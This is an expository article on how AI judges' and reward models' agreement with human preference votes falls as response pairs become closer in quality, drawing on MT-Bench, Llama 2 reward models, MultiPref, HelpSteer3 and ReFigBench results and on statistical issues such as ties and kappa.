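# How AI judge agreement with humans falls as the quality gap between responses narrows

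## What does it mean for an AI judge to agree with humans?

An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses, usually those of other language models. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots and test new versions of their products because human ratings cost more and take longer to collect. The practice depends on the empirical claim that the judge usually picks the response a human would have picked. How often it does so varies with the quality gap, which is how much better one response is than the other. Measuring that variation requires a definition of agreement, and different definitions give substantially different results.

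In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two responses and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example where a user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, each respond with a list of seven tips. Both lists cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and table manners. GPT-3.5's also covers dress and a few phrases of Japanese, while Vicuna's covers formal meetings and indirect communication.

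The judge in this example is GPT-4, prompted to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the responses' length and order, and to explain its verdict briefly before giving it. When GPT-3.5's response came first, GPT-4 described it as more detailed and picked it, but when the order was reversed, GPT-4 described Vicuna's response as more detailed and picked that one. This is a close pair, one with a small quality gap, and it is hard to say what the right vote would have been. The flipped verdict shows position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

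A reward model is also used to compare responses, but developers train it to output one number per response. In the usual design, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, a language model takes the prompt and a single response as input, and a final linear layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. The response with the higher score wins the comparison. An AI judge needs no such training and writes its verdict in words. *RightDiff* (2026) treats AI judges and reward models as separate families and adds a third, generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) instead classes the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. Results for a prompted judge may not carry over to a trained scorer, so it matters which one a study tested, regardless of the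 name used.

### The agreement rate and the treatment of ties

The agreement rate between two raters is the share of response pairs on which they choose the same response. For groups of raters, Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen rater from each group will give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. When both groups are human, the two raters must be different people.

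Agreement rates also depend on how a study treats ties. It can drop every comparison in which either rater declared a tie and compute agreement on the decisive votes that remain, or it can keep the tie as a third verdict, so that two raters who both say "tie" count as agreeing. Two raters who guess at random between two options match half the time (½ × ½ + ½ × ½). With three equally likely options, they match a third of the time (3 × ⅓ × ⅓). An agreement rate of 60% is therefore only 10 percentage points above chance when ties are dropped, compared with about 27 points when they are kept.

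Judges and humans also use ties differently. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, human annotators named a winner in 2,990 of 4,270 valid annotations. The AI judge gave each submission a numerical score. Two scores were rarely equal, so the judge almost never matched a human tie, and this lowered three-way agreement. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, some AI judges call ties far more often than others, and this shifts their agreement with one another even after a correction for chance.

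### The 2023 MT-Bench study

The claim that AI judges match humans goes back largely to the study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered all of them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The human judges were 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. On the voting page, the researchers asked them to use the tie button sparingly.

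GPT-4 judged every pair of responses twice, once in each order. If the verdict flipped, as it did for the Japanese etiquette lists, the study recorded a tie. A human tie in this dataset means that a person saw no winner, but a GPT-4 tie can also mean that the verdict depended on the order.

The same study ran a second comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. These are the agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues report under both tie rules:

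| Raters compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and human, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Human and human, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and human, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Human and human, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and user, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and user, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
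| Claude and user, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |

In the widely cited figures, which exclude ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the first-turn figures are 66% and 63%, and on the second turn two humans agreed with each other one percentage point more often than GPT-4 agreed with a human.

Excluding ties removes 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human, leaving 859. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of the excluded comparisons, where agreement means that both called a tie. So the 85% covers only comparisons in which both raters picked a winner, and the excluded ones probably include a large share of the close pairs.

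The tie rule can also change how judges compare. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by four points when ties are dropped and by ten when they are counted. GPT-3.5 produced fewer decisive verdicts (1,567 against GPT-4's 1,944), which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to stronger position bias. Dropping ties means a judge's score isn't lowered by the pairs it could not decide consistently.

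GPT-4 can agree with humans more often (85%) than humans agree with each other (81%) without being a better rater than a person. Zheng and colleagues show why with an example in which three humans vote A, A and B on a pair of responses. Only one of the three possible pairings of humans agrees, so human-human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three humans, so its agreement is two thirds. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will beat the human-human figure, although it will still fall short of 100% wherever humans split.

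When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. So in many of these disagreements, GPT-4 had not made an obvious mistake. But the 34% does not show that GPT-4 was right, because a fluent argument for one side, with none for the other, may well sway someone who was undecided.

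Papers still use the 2023 figures as a yardstick. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), for instance, compares them with its own 79.8% agreement between automated and human labels. But the figures are out of date as a description of current judges, since GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals have long had successors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 newer judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons in March and April 2026. Agreement with the human votes ranged from 79% to 85%, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both at about 85%.

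GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often three years earlier. The two results are not exactly comparable, because Norman and colleagues dropped only the pairs that the human had called a tie, and they suppressed the reasoning traces of models that normally produce one. Still, the same 21 judges ranged from 65% to 96% on JudgeBench, a dataset whose labels record which response is objectively correct. Better models score much higher on JudgeBench but hardly any higher on MT-Bench, so something about the human votes on MT-Bench seems to limit agreement.

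### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa puts rates with different chance levels on one scale. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ for the rate that chance alone would produce. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates $p_e$ by multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding up the products. If both raters say "first", "second" and "tie" a third of the time each, $p_e$ is 1/3. GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties counted gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. For the 85% agreement with ties dropped, $p_e$ is 1/2 and kappa is 0.70. Correcting for chance does not reconcile the two tie rules, because they cover different sets of comparisons.

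Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 for 21 judges on MT-Bench, between 34 and 41 points below the raw agreement rates, and they attribute the whole difference to chance agreement. Chance agreement alone would not produce so large a gap. With a chance level of one third, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa near 0.48 corresponds to roughly 65% agreement over three verdicts, almost exactly GPT-4's rate in 2023 with ties counted. Their kappa probably includes ties while their raw rate leaves them out, in which case a good part of the gap comes from the tie rule.

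Kappa can also mislead when one verdict dominates. RewardBench, another dataset in the same study, pairs a human-preferred response with a rejected one for each question. The standard loading script always puts the preferred response first, so the human label is "first" on every item. A judge that picks the first response 90% of the time then has an observed agreement of 90% and a chance agreement of 90%, so its kappa is zero however good it is. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get a usable figure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets are imbalanced by design.

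Human raters do reach high kappas on some material. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human annotators on 1,994 items. The average kappa between two humans was 0.80, and 27 of the judges qualified as human-level. This is a chance-corrected version of the 2023 claim, but we can infer little about MT-Bench from it, because the data are different and kappa depends on the items as well as the raters.

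### Four measures of the quality gap

All of these statistics average over the pairs in a dataset, and some pairs in MT-Bench are very easy. When GPT-4 graded the models' responses out of ten, LLaMA-13B's averaged 2.6 and its own averaged 9.0. Few raters would hesitate between two responses that far apart. Sorting pairs by difficulty requires a measure of the quality gap, and researchers use four.

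The simplest measure of the quality gap is the rater's stated strength of preference. The rater says whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better, which shows how large the difference looks to one person.

The split of votes among several raters shows how much people agree about a pair. Measuring it requires repeated votes on the same pair, which many datasets lack. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had them for 140 pairs of political statements. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, and no scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of those judgements. A vote split can also differ sharply from how strongly raters say they prefer a response. If half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the split is even although nobody finds the pair close.

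A third measure is the difference between the two responses' scores. These can be the AI judge's own scores or gold rewards, which are scores from a trusted model or program that a study treats as the true quality. The measure is only as accurate as the scorer. *ReFigBench* uses the judge's own scores, which are easy to get for every pair, but if the judge scores a response wrongly, the measured gap will be wrong too.

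The difference in win rate between the two models that wrote the responses measures how unequal the models are overall. It only roughly indicates the gap between two particular responses, since a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. Even so, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate grew.

An average of 85% can result from very different patterns along any of these scales. A judge could agree with humans on 85% of pairs at every level of difficulty. It could also agree on every clear pair and only at chance, 50% of the time, on the rest, if the rest made up 30% of the data. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched the human choice in exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges whose errors fell on pairs with a large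 gap produced much worse rankings than judges whose errors were spread evenly, even though their agreement rates were identical.

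## How far does agreement fall as humans' stated preference weakens?

In 2023, while building its Llama 2 chat models, Meta computed agreement separately for strong and weak preferences. Annotators each wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". They had to pick a winner, so random guessing would agree with them 50% of the time.

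Meta used these comparisons to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table shows the share of test pairs on which each reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher.

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
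| Safety model, safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

On the weakest preferences, every model's accuracy is within about five points of chance. Accuracy drops most at the top of the scale. The safety model loses 18 points on its own data between "significantly better" and "better", then 10 to 11 points at each later step. So accuracy falls a long way even before the stated preference weakens to "slightly better".

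Good and poor scorers also differ most in accuracy when the human preference is strong. On helpfulness data, the helpfulness model beats the safety model by 16 points when the annotator saw a significant difference and by 2.5 points when the annotator was unsure. A scorer can still be inaccurate when humans see a large gap, as the safety model, which had learned mainly from safety comparisons, agreed with annotators on only 64.6% of the pairs where they rated one response significantly better.

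Meta's training method may have added to the slope. The reward models learned by minimising this loss on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r - m)$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator stated a stronger preference, so the loss on a strongly rated pair stays high until the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. Meta found that the margin improved accuracy especially on pairs that were easier to separate. A prompted AI judge has not been trained on the annotators' ratings, so its agreement with them could fall less steeply as their preferences weaken.

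Meta tested one prompted judge, GPT-4, by asking it to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, but Meta did not break these results down by strength of preference. In the same year, GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench labellers on 85% of decisive votes. The responses in Meta's pairs were probably much closer in quality, since both came from variants of its own models and annotators had to choose even when unsure.

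### Sorting pairs by how people voted

Few published studies report how a prompted AI judge's accuracy varies with the stated strength of human preferences, although at least two public datasets record both preference strength and several votes per pair. The closest evidence comes from studies that sort items by how much their raters agreed.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, propose routinely grouping items by how much their human labels vary. They call this variation human label uncertainty and measure it mainly by the share of raters who gave the most common label. If three of five raters gave that label, the share is 60%. Within each group, they compute the judge's agreement with humans and the humans' agreement with each other.

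Elangovan and colleagues got their clearest results from a task with no competing responses. In natural language inference, a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people had labelled each of about 10,000 items in one part of a dataset called MNLI. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet label every item 20 times and compared its most common label with the human majority. The two matched on 89% of the items where all five people agreed, 78% where four agreed, and 61% where three or fewer did.

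The average over all items doesn't show this fall. Elangovan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters. Over all items, alpha was 0.70 between humans and 0.72 between the human majority and the judge, so the judge appears to do as well as a person. On the items where humans agreed least, the figures were 0.04 and 0.37, so the judge appears far better. On the unanimous items, they were 1.00 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that a judge seems to approximate the human majority mostly because human labels are noisy.

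They demonstrate the effect with a judge that labels at random. Suppose two people each label an item yes or no. If they disagree, their agreement with each other is zero, but any third label must match one of them. A dataset with enough such items can make a random labeller look better than a human rater. As the humans agree on a larger share of items, the random labeller falls behind.

On unanimous items, the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates the judge's shortfall against a new human rater. The researchers selected those items because all five people agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree with them. Still, the judge's 20 labels per item agreed almost perfectly with each other, with an alpha of 0.97 on the unanimous items, so its misses there were mostly consistent errors that another run would probably have repeated.

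Elangovan and colleagues also applied the method to MT-Bench response pairs that had at least three human votes. The table shows how often each judge matched the human majority, with a tie as a possible third verdict. "Split" means that at least 60% but less than 80% of raters chose the most common verdict.

| Models that wrote the responses | Human votes | Response pairs | GPT-4 as judge | Claude 3 Sonnet as judge |
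|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | Unanimous | 26 | 85% | 92% |
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | Split | 18 | 67% | 50% |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | Unanimous | 14 | 57% | 43% |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | Split | 21 | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Unanimous | 11 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Split | 20 | 55% | 50% |

Both judges do worse on split votes than on unanimous ones in two of the three match-ups, but better in the third, Claude-v1 against GPT-3.5. The groups are so small that a single verdict can move a rate by nine points. Across all three match-ups, GPT-4 falls from about 78% on 51 unanimous pairs to 66% on 59 split ones, and Claude 3 Sonnet falls from about 73% to 56%. The results are consistent with a fall of 12 to 17 points but don't establish one, because differences of that size could still arise by chance with so few pairs (neither is statistically significant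 at the usual 5% level).

The chance-corrected scores are even harder to interpret. When the raters were unanimous on Alpaca-13B against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, yet its alpha was −0.05. Humans preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of those cases, so one verdict dominated, as it did on RewardBench when kappa was misleading. For groups sorted by vote split, the raw agreement rate is easier to interpret, as long as the chance level is reported with it.

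For tasks that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that does not treat the majority as the right answer. They group items by their most common human verdict, pool the human votes in each group, and calculate how far the distribution of the judge's verdicts is from the distribution of those votes. Zero means the two are identical. In comparisons of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet came closer to the human distribution than GPT-4 did (0.13 against 0.18), although it matched the majority less often (50% against 61%). A judge can reproduce the overall mix of human votes and still disagree with humans on individual pairs, so this measure can supplement pair-by-pair agreement but not replace it.

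When people score texts one at a time, an AI judge's agreement with them can fall or rise as they agree less with each other. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), three people rated each item in one dataset. All three agreed on 25.9% of the items, two agreed on 53.3%, and no two agreed on the rest. Scores from GPT-4o and a Llama model tracked the human scores less closely as agreement among the raters fell. On some of the study's essay data, though, the AI scores agreed better with the combined human scores even though the raters disagreed more. Elangovan and colleagues found something similar for summaries rated on coherence. Mistral Large's alpha with the median human rating was 0.35 where the raters were unanimous and 0.55 where fewer than 60% of them gave the median score.

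### Newer judges on MultiPref

MultiPref is a more recent source of repeated votes. It has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models, and two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each one on a five-point scale. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, gave a sample of 2,500 comparisons to three open-weight judges released in 2026, using the same scale and showing each pair in both orders. These are the rates at which the judges matched each group's majority label, on the comparisons where reversing the order did not change the verdict:

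| Judge | Comparisons | Match with experts | Match with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These rates are low, even for three-way verdicts. They probably also overstate agreement, because they exclude comparisons on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, and many of those were likely close pairs. But some of the mismatch comes from the human labels. The two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. When they disagreed, there was no majority and a tie-breaking rule supplied the label, so a judge's mismatch with that label may be weak evidence of poor judgment.

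Jha does not sort these results by strength of preference, but does report how often the judges matched each group when the expert and crowd labels differed. They matched the experts on 33% to 34% of those comparisons and the crowd on 40% to 46%. If those figures cover the same comparisons as the table, together they imply a match rate of about 60% where the two groups agreed. The rate would then be roughly 15 to 27 points lower where the groups differed, depending on the judge and on which group's label counts as correct. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no judge can match two conflicting labels at once.

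*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used MultiPref to test whether an AI judge names a winner less often when human raters disagree, regardless of whether it picks the right one. The judge named a winner on 73.1% of pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, 73.8% where raters held opposing preferences, and 76.0% where raters significantly preferred opposite responses. The rate fell only on pairs that most raters had called a tie, to 42.6%.

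The judge's decisiveness therefore did not depend on how much people disagreed. The judge was less decisive when people saw little difference between the responses, but stayed decisive when they saw a large difference and disagreed about which was better. Vote splits alone do not separate these two kinds of pair, which is a good reason to sort results by strength of preference as well.

### How reliable is a rater's "slightly better"?

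Sorting pairs by stated strength assumes that a strength label reflects something about the pair and not just the person who gave it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* allows a partial test of this assumption. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each of more than 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie.

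*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method that uses preference strength, also audits these labels. For each pair, the audit set one rater's vote aside and checked whether the others all favoured the same response. If they did, it averaged the strength of their preferences and recorded whether the remaining rater had voted the same way. The remaining rater agreed in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and in 100% of the 3,929 cases where it was higher.

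The way Wang and colleagues cleaned the dataset guarantees the 100%, so the figure doesn't show that strength labels are reliable. For each pair, they kept only the three votes closest to each other, and they discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. If two of the remaining raters voted +2, a third who preferred the other response would have voted −1 or lower, at least three points away, and the pair would have been discarded. An opposing vote can survive only when both of the other raters chose "slightly better".

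The audit is therefore informative only about those cases. The published averages imply that these cases make up a little over half of the lowest group, and that the third rater disagreed in about 7% of them. Even that figure is too optimistic for ordinary raters, since the cleaning may already have removed a dissenting fourth or fifth vote. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* warns that the 100% does not mean universal agreement, because the audit counts only cases where the other raters were unanimous.

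The choice of raters may also affect strength labels. Scale AI managed the raters for the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and their combined ratings cluster around "better" in either direction. Another company, Translated, managed the raters for the multilingual part, where ratings cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and so produced smaller differences. If the first explanation is right, Translated's raters would label some pairs "slightly better" that Scale AI's would label "better", and a judge's accuracy on "slightly better" pairs would depend on which company's raters labelled them.

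Random errors in the labels would make the measured fall too small. A judge might be right on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. If there are equal numbers of each and raters put a fifth of each kind in the wrong category, the judge's accuracy would be 83% on the pairs labelled clear (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55) and 62% on those labelled close. The measured fall would be 21 points, although the true fall is 35.

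Other errors could exaggerate the fall. In Meta's data, the same person chose the better response and rated how much better it was. An annotator who overlooked a factual mistake might choose the wrong response and mark it only slightly better, whereas someone who noticed the mistake would have strongly preferred the other one. A judge that detects the mistake is then marked as disagreeing on a pair labeled as close, even though one response is clearly better.

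Using vote splits to measure the strength of a preference avoids relying on one person, but a handful of votes is only a rough guide to the wider population. If 70% of people would prefer one response, three random raters will agree unanimously 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). If 90% would prefer it, three raters will split 27% of the time. In a study with three votes per pair, the unanimous group therefore contains many pairs that divide people, and the split group contains some pairs on which people largely agree.

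MultiPref could support a cleaner test because it has four votes on every pair. A study could measure the strength of preference from three raters' votes and score an AI judge against the fourth, so that it never uses the same vote both to sort a pair by strength and to grade the judge. Scoring one of those three raters against the fourth on the same pairs would show how far human agreement falls over the same range.

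## Does the fall appear under other measures of the quality gap?

Agreement between AI judges and humans also falls when researchers measure the quality gap without asking raters how strongly they prefer a response, but the size of the fall depends on the measure. In one dataset, the same judge's agreement with the same human votes drops by 40 percentage points under one measure and by 10 under another. Some measures would show a fall even if a judge were equally reliable on every pair.

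### Win rates of the competing models

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated a separate agreement rate for each of the 15 pairings of their six models, counting only decisive votes.

Each of those 15 rates averages over response pairs that may differ greatly in difficulty. A single win-rate difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, hides how the gap between them varies by subject. Their win rates were 76.6% and 52.8% on science and engineering questions, but almost equal on coding questions (56.3% and 55.0%). The researchers attributed the similar coding rates to both models failing some of the hard questions.

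The rates are also imprecise. MT-Bench's first turn has 859 decisive comparisons between GPT-4 and a human, an average of about 57 per pairing. With 57 comparisons, a true agreement rate of 70% could easily be measured as anything from 58% to 82%.

Agreement would rise with the win-rate difference even if the judge ignored the responses and always voted for the model with the better overall record. Such a judge would agree with humans 95% of the time when they prefer that model in 95% of decisive votes, and 50% of the time when the two models are evenly matched. GPT-4's near-perfect agreement on the most unequal pairings is therefore weak evidence that it can judge individual responses, since always picking the stronger model would have done almost as well. Its 70% agreement on the most even pairings is better evidence, because the same strategy would probably have scored not much above 50%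 there.

Later Chatbot Arena votes suggest how low agreement can go when all the competing models are strong. For the benchmark of reward models and AI judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16,038 votes on responses from 20 popular, high-performing models, which they expected to be harder to evaluate. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the decisive votes. In 2023, GPT-4 had agreed with 87% of decisive Arena votes, but the models then included much weaker ones such as Dolly-12B and LLaMA-13B.

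The closer competition probably explains only part of that 19-point difference. The 2023 figure also excludes GPT-4's own ties and flipped verdicts, which probably occurred on hard pairs, whereas Frick and colleagues excluded only the ties that users declared.

### The judge's own scores

*ReFigBench* allows a finer sort because its judge scored every slide. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, made the slides from 1,000 diagrams in research papers. Four models each used two methods, and one of them, GPT-5.5, ran in two software environments, which made ten configurations and 10,000 slides.

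OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored each slide separately out of 100, with up to 20 points for text, 30 for structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability and 10 for visual detail. It received the original diagram, a picture of the slide and a list of the objects on it.

The human annotators saw the original diagram and two anonymous slides, with a short summary of how editable each slide was. They chose the better slide or declared a tie, but did not score either one. For each of the 2,990 decisive votes, the researchers calculated the difference between the two slides' scores and checked whether the annotator had chosen the higher-scoring slide.

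| Difference between GPT-5.4's two scores | Decisive human votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to less than 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to less than 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

The judge agreed with humans on 72.4% of all 2,990 votes, above the 59% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. When the scores differed by less than two points, agreement was 46.7%, no better than chance, though with only 306 votes that rate is not reliably below 50%. This group also seems to include slides with equal scores, since the four groups add up to all 2,990 votes, and the researchers do not explain how they counted ties. Averaging three scoring runs raised the lowest rate to 53.2% and the highest to 90.9%.

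In the same votes, agreement falls much less when the quality gap is measured without the judge's scores. Agreement was 75.3% when the two slides came from different models or software environments. It was 65.1% for what the researchers describe as the closest match-ups, in which the same model made both slides in the same environment using its two different methods.

Not all of them were close, however. *ReFigBench* also ranks the ten configurations by Elo ratings based on human votes. The two methods were 2 Elo points apart for Claude Opus 4.6 but 159 points apart for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex environment, enough for the stronger method to win about 71% of the time. Comparing only evenly matched configurations might show agreement falling by more than 10 points.

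### Why a score difference measures the judge's confidence

The researchers sorted the pairs by GPT-5.4's own scores, which contain errors, so the 40-point fall in the table does not show that GPT-5.4 is 40 points worse at judging slides of nearly equal quality. Its scores for the same slide typically varied by 3 to 4 points from run to run. If the errors on two slides are independent, the difference between their scores varies by 4 to 5 points.

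Error of that size can produce a steep fall with no variation in the true quality gap. Suppose that one slide in every pair is exactly 4 points better and that humans always choose it. Suppose also that the judge's score difference equals the true 4 points plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The judge then favours the better slide in 79% of pairs. When its two scores differ by $m$ points, the probability that it has favoured the better slide is

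$$P(\text{correct} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.32m}}$$

The 0.32 is twice the true gap divided by the square of the error (2 × 4 / 5²). The judge is right 98% of the time when its scores differ by 12 points, 92% at 7.5 points, 72% at 3 points and 58% at 1 point. This is also a fall of 40 percentage points, even though every pair has the same true gap. It happens because only a very large error can produce a wrong verdict with a wide margin, so most of the judge's mistakes are among the pairs with small margins.

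The quality gap between slides in *ReFigBench* does vary, so error of this kind may not account for the whole fall. But the table measures only how well the size of the judge's margin predicts a human vote, and in that sense whether the judge's confidence is justified.

A small margin can also hide large differences that cancel out. GPT-5.5 rebuilt a diagram of a video restoration system with nearly every arrow reversed, so the slide showed the opposite of the published computation. GPT-5.4 gave it 10 of 30 points for structure but 22 of 25 for editability, and the total looked unremarkable. A faithful slide that was harder to edit could have received a similar score, though anyone who needed a correct diagram would have strongly preferred it.

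Humans and the judge also seem to have weighed the criteria differently. In all five cases where one model used both methods in the same environment, the more specialised method produced slides that scored lower on editability. Human annotators still preferred that method in four of the five cases, but the judge favoured the other method in two of those four. Some of the disagreement on same-model pairs may therefore come from this difference in weighting, even where the slides are easy to tell apart.

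The researchers treat differences of less than two points as ties because they consider such slides equally good. But the annotators chose a winner in all 306 votes in that group, even though they could have declared a tie.

A check across all 4,270 annotations, including human ties, also gives the interpretation little support. Three-way agreement was 51.2% when only equal scores counted as a tie for the judge, 52.6% when differences of up to two points counted, and 50.9% when differences of up to five counted. If small score differences reliably identified the pairs that people find equal, counting them as ties should have raised agreement by more.

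Margins from different judges are not on the same scale. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, scored the same 10,000 slides as GPT-5.4 and ranked the configurations almost identically. But it gave every configuration a higher average, and its averages spanned about 22 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5.4. A ten-point margin from Qwen may therefore reflect a smaller quality gap than the same margin from GPT-5.4, so comparing the two judges at equal margins could be misleading.

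Many judges' scores are too coarse for this kind of sorting. GPT-5.4 gave equal totals to only about 5% of the same-model pairs, probably because it used a 100-point scale with five separate parts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge that scored responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a coarser scale. That judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, which would all fall into a single group with a margin of zero.

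A judge could still detect differences between the responses in those tied pairs. Landesberg measured how much better a judge's choices were than random ones, as a share of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. Choosing between two responses by their separate scores achieved 21.1% of that improvement, while asking the judge to compare them directly achieved 61.2%. The margin was often zero only because the scoring scale was too coarse to separate the responses.

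*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar problem with scores that cluster near the top of the scale. Some judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to responses that had lost a comparison. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. The preferences in that test came from GPT-4, so the results don't measure agreement with people, but they do show how often separate scores fail to rank two responses. At least one rating in five also differed from the score the judge gave most often, and on a compressed scale a one-point change can easily reverse a ranking.

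Brocai and Becker recommend sorting pairs by how far apart the texts or systems are in a ranking, preferably one made by humans. A human ranking would keep the judge's errors from affecting which pairs count as close, but it requires enough human ratings to build.

### Gold rewards

Gold rewards remove the human rater from the comparison. Researchers test how often an evaluator ranks pairs of responses in the same order as the trusted scorer, which may be a large reward model or a program that checks answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy this way. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, with $r_G$ as the gold reward and $r_{RM}$ as the score from the reward model under test,

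$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r_{RM}(x,y) - r_{RM}(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

The expression inside the outer brackets is 1 when both scorers favour the same response and 0 when they don't. $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the response pairs, so a pair with a small gold difference counts as much as a pair with a large one. To measure the fall, a study would have to calculate accuracy separately for pairs with small, medium and large gold differences.

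Human disagreement cannot contribute to a fall measured this way, because each response has one gold score and every pair with unequal scores has one right answer. If accuracy still drops as the gold difference shrinks, the evaluator is making more errors, at least by the gold scorer's standard. That standard may be unreliable on close pairs. When a large reward model scores two responses almost equally, which one scores higher may be an accident of its training, so an evaluator that disagrees is not necessarily wrong.

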